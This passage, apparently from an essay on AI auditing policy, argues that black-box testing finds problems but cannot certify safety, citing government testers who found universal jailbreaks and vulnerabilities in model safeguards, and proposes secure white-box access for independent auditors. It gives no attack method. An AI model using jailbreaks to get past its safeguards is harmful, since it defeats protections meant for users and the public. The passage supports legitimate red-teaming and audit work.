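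One argument for black-box tests is that they match the access most real attackers have and have been productive, with the UK AI Security Institute finding a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. This is a good reason to use black-box tests to find problems, but not to rely on a clean result. Developers also worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the developer's premises or run white-box tests through an interface that doesn't give them the weights, with contracts to protect what they learn.

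Anthropic gave several early versions of its constitutional classifiers to British and American government testers, who found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment. A developer can restrict a model's release and still allow thorough scrutiny, because giving a few auditors deep access does not make the model more available to the public. But an auditor who needs the developer's invitation may hesitate to publish an unwelcome result, so the developer should not be the only one choosing auditors.
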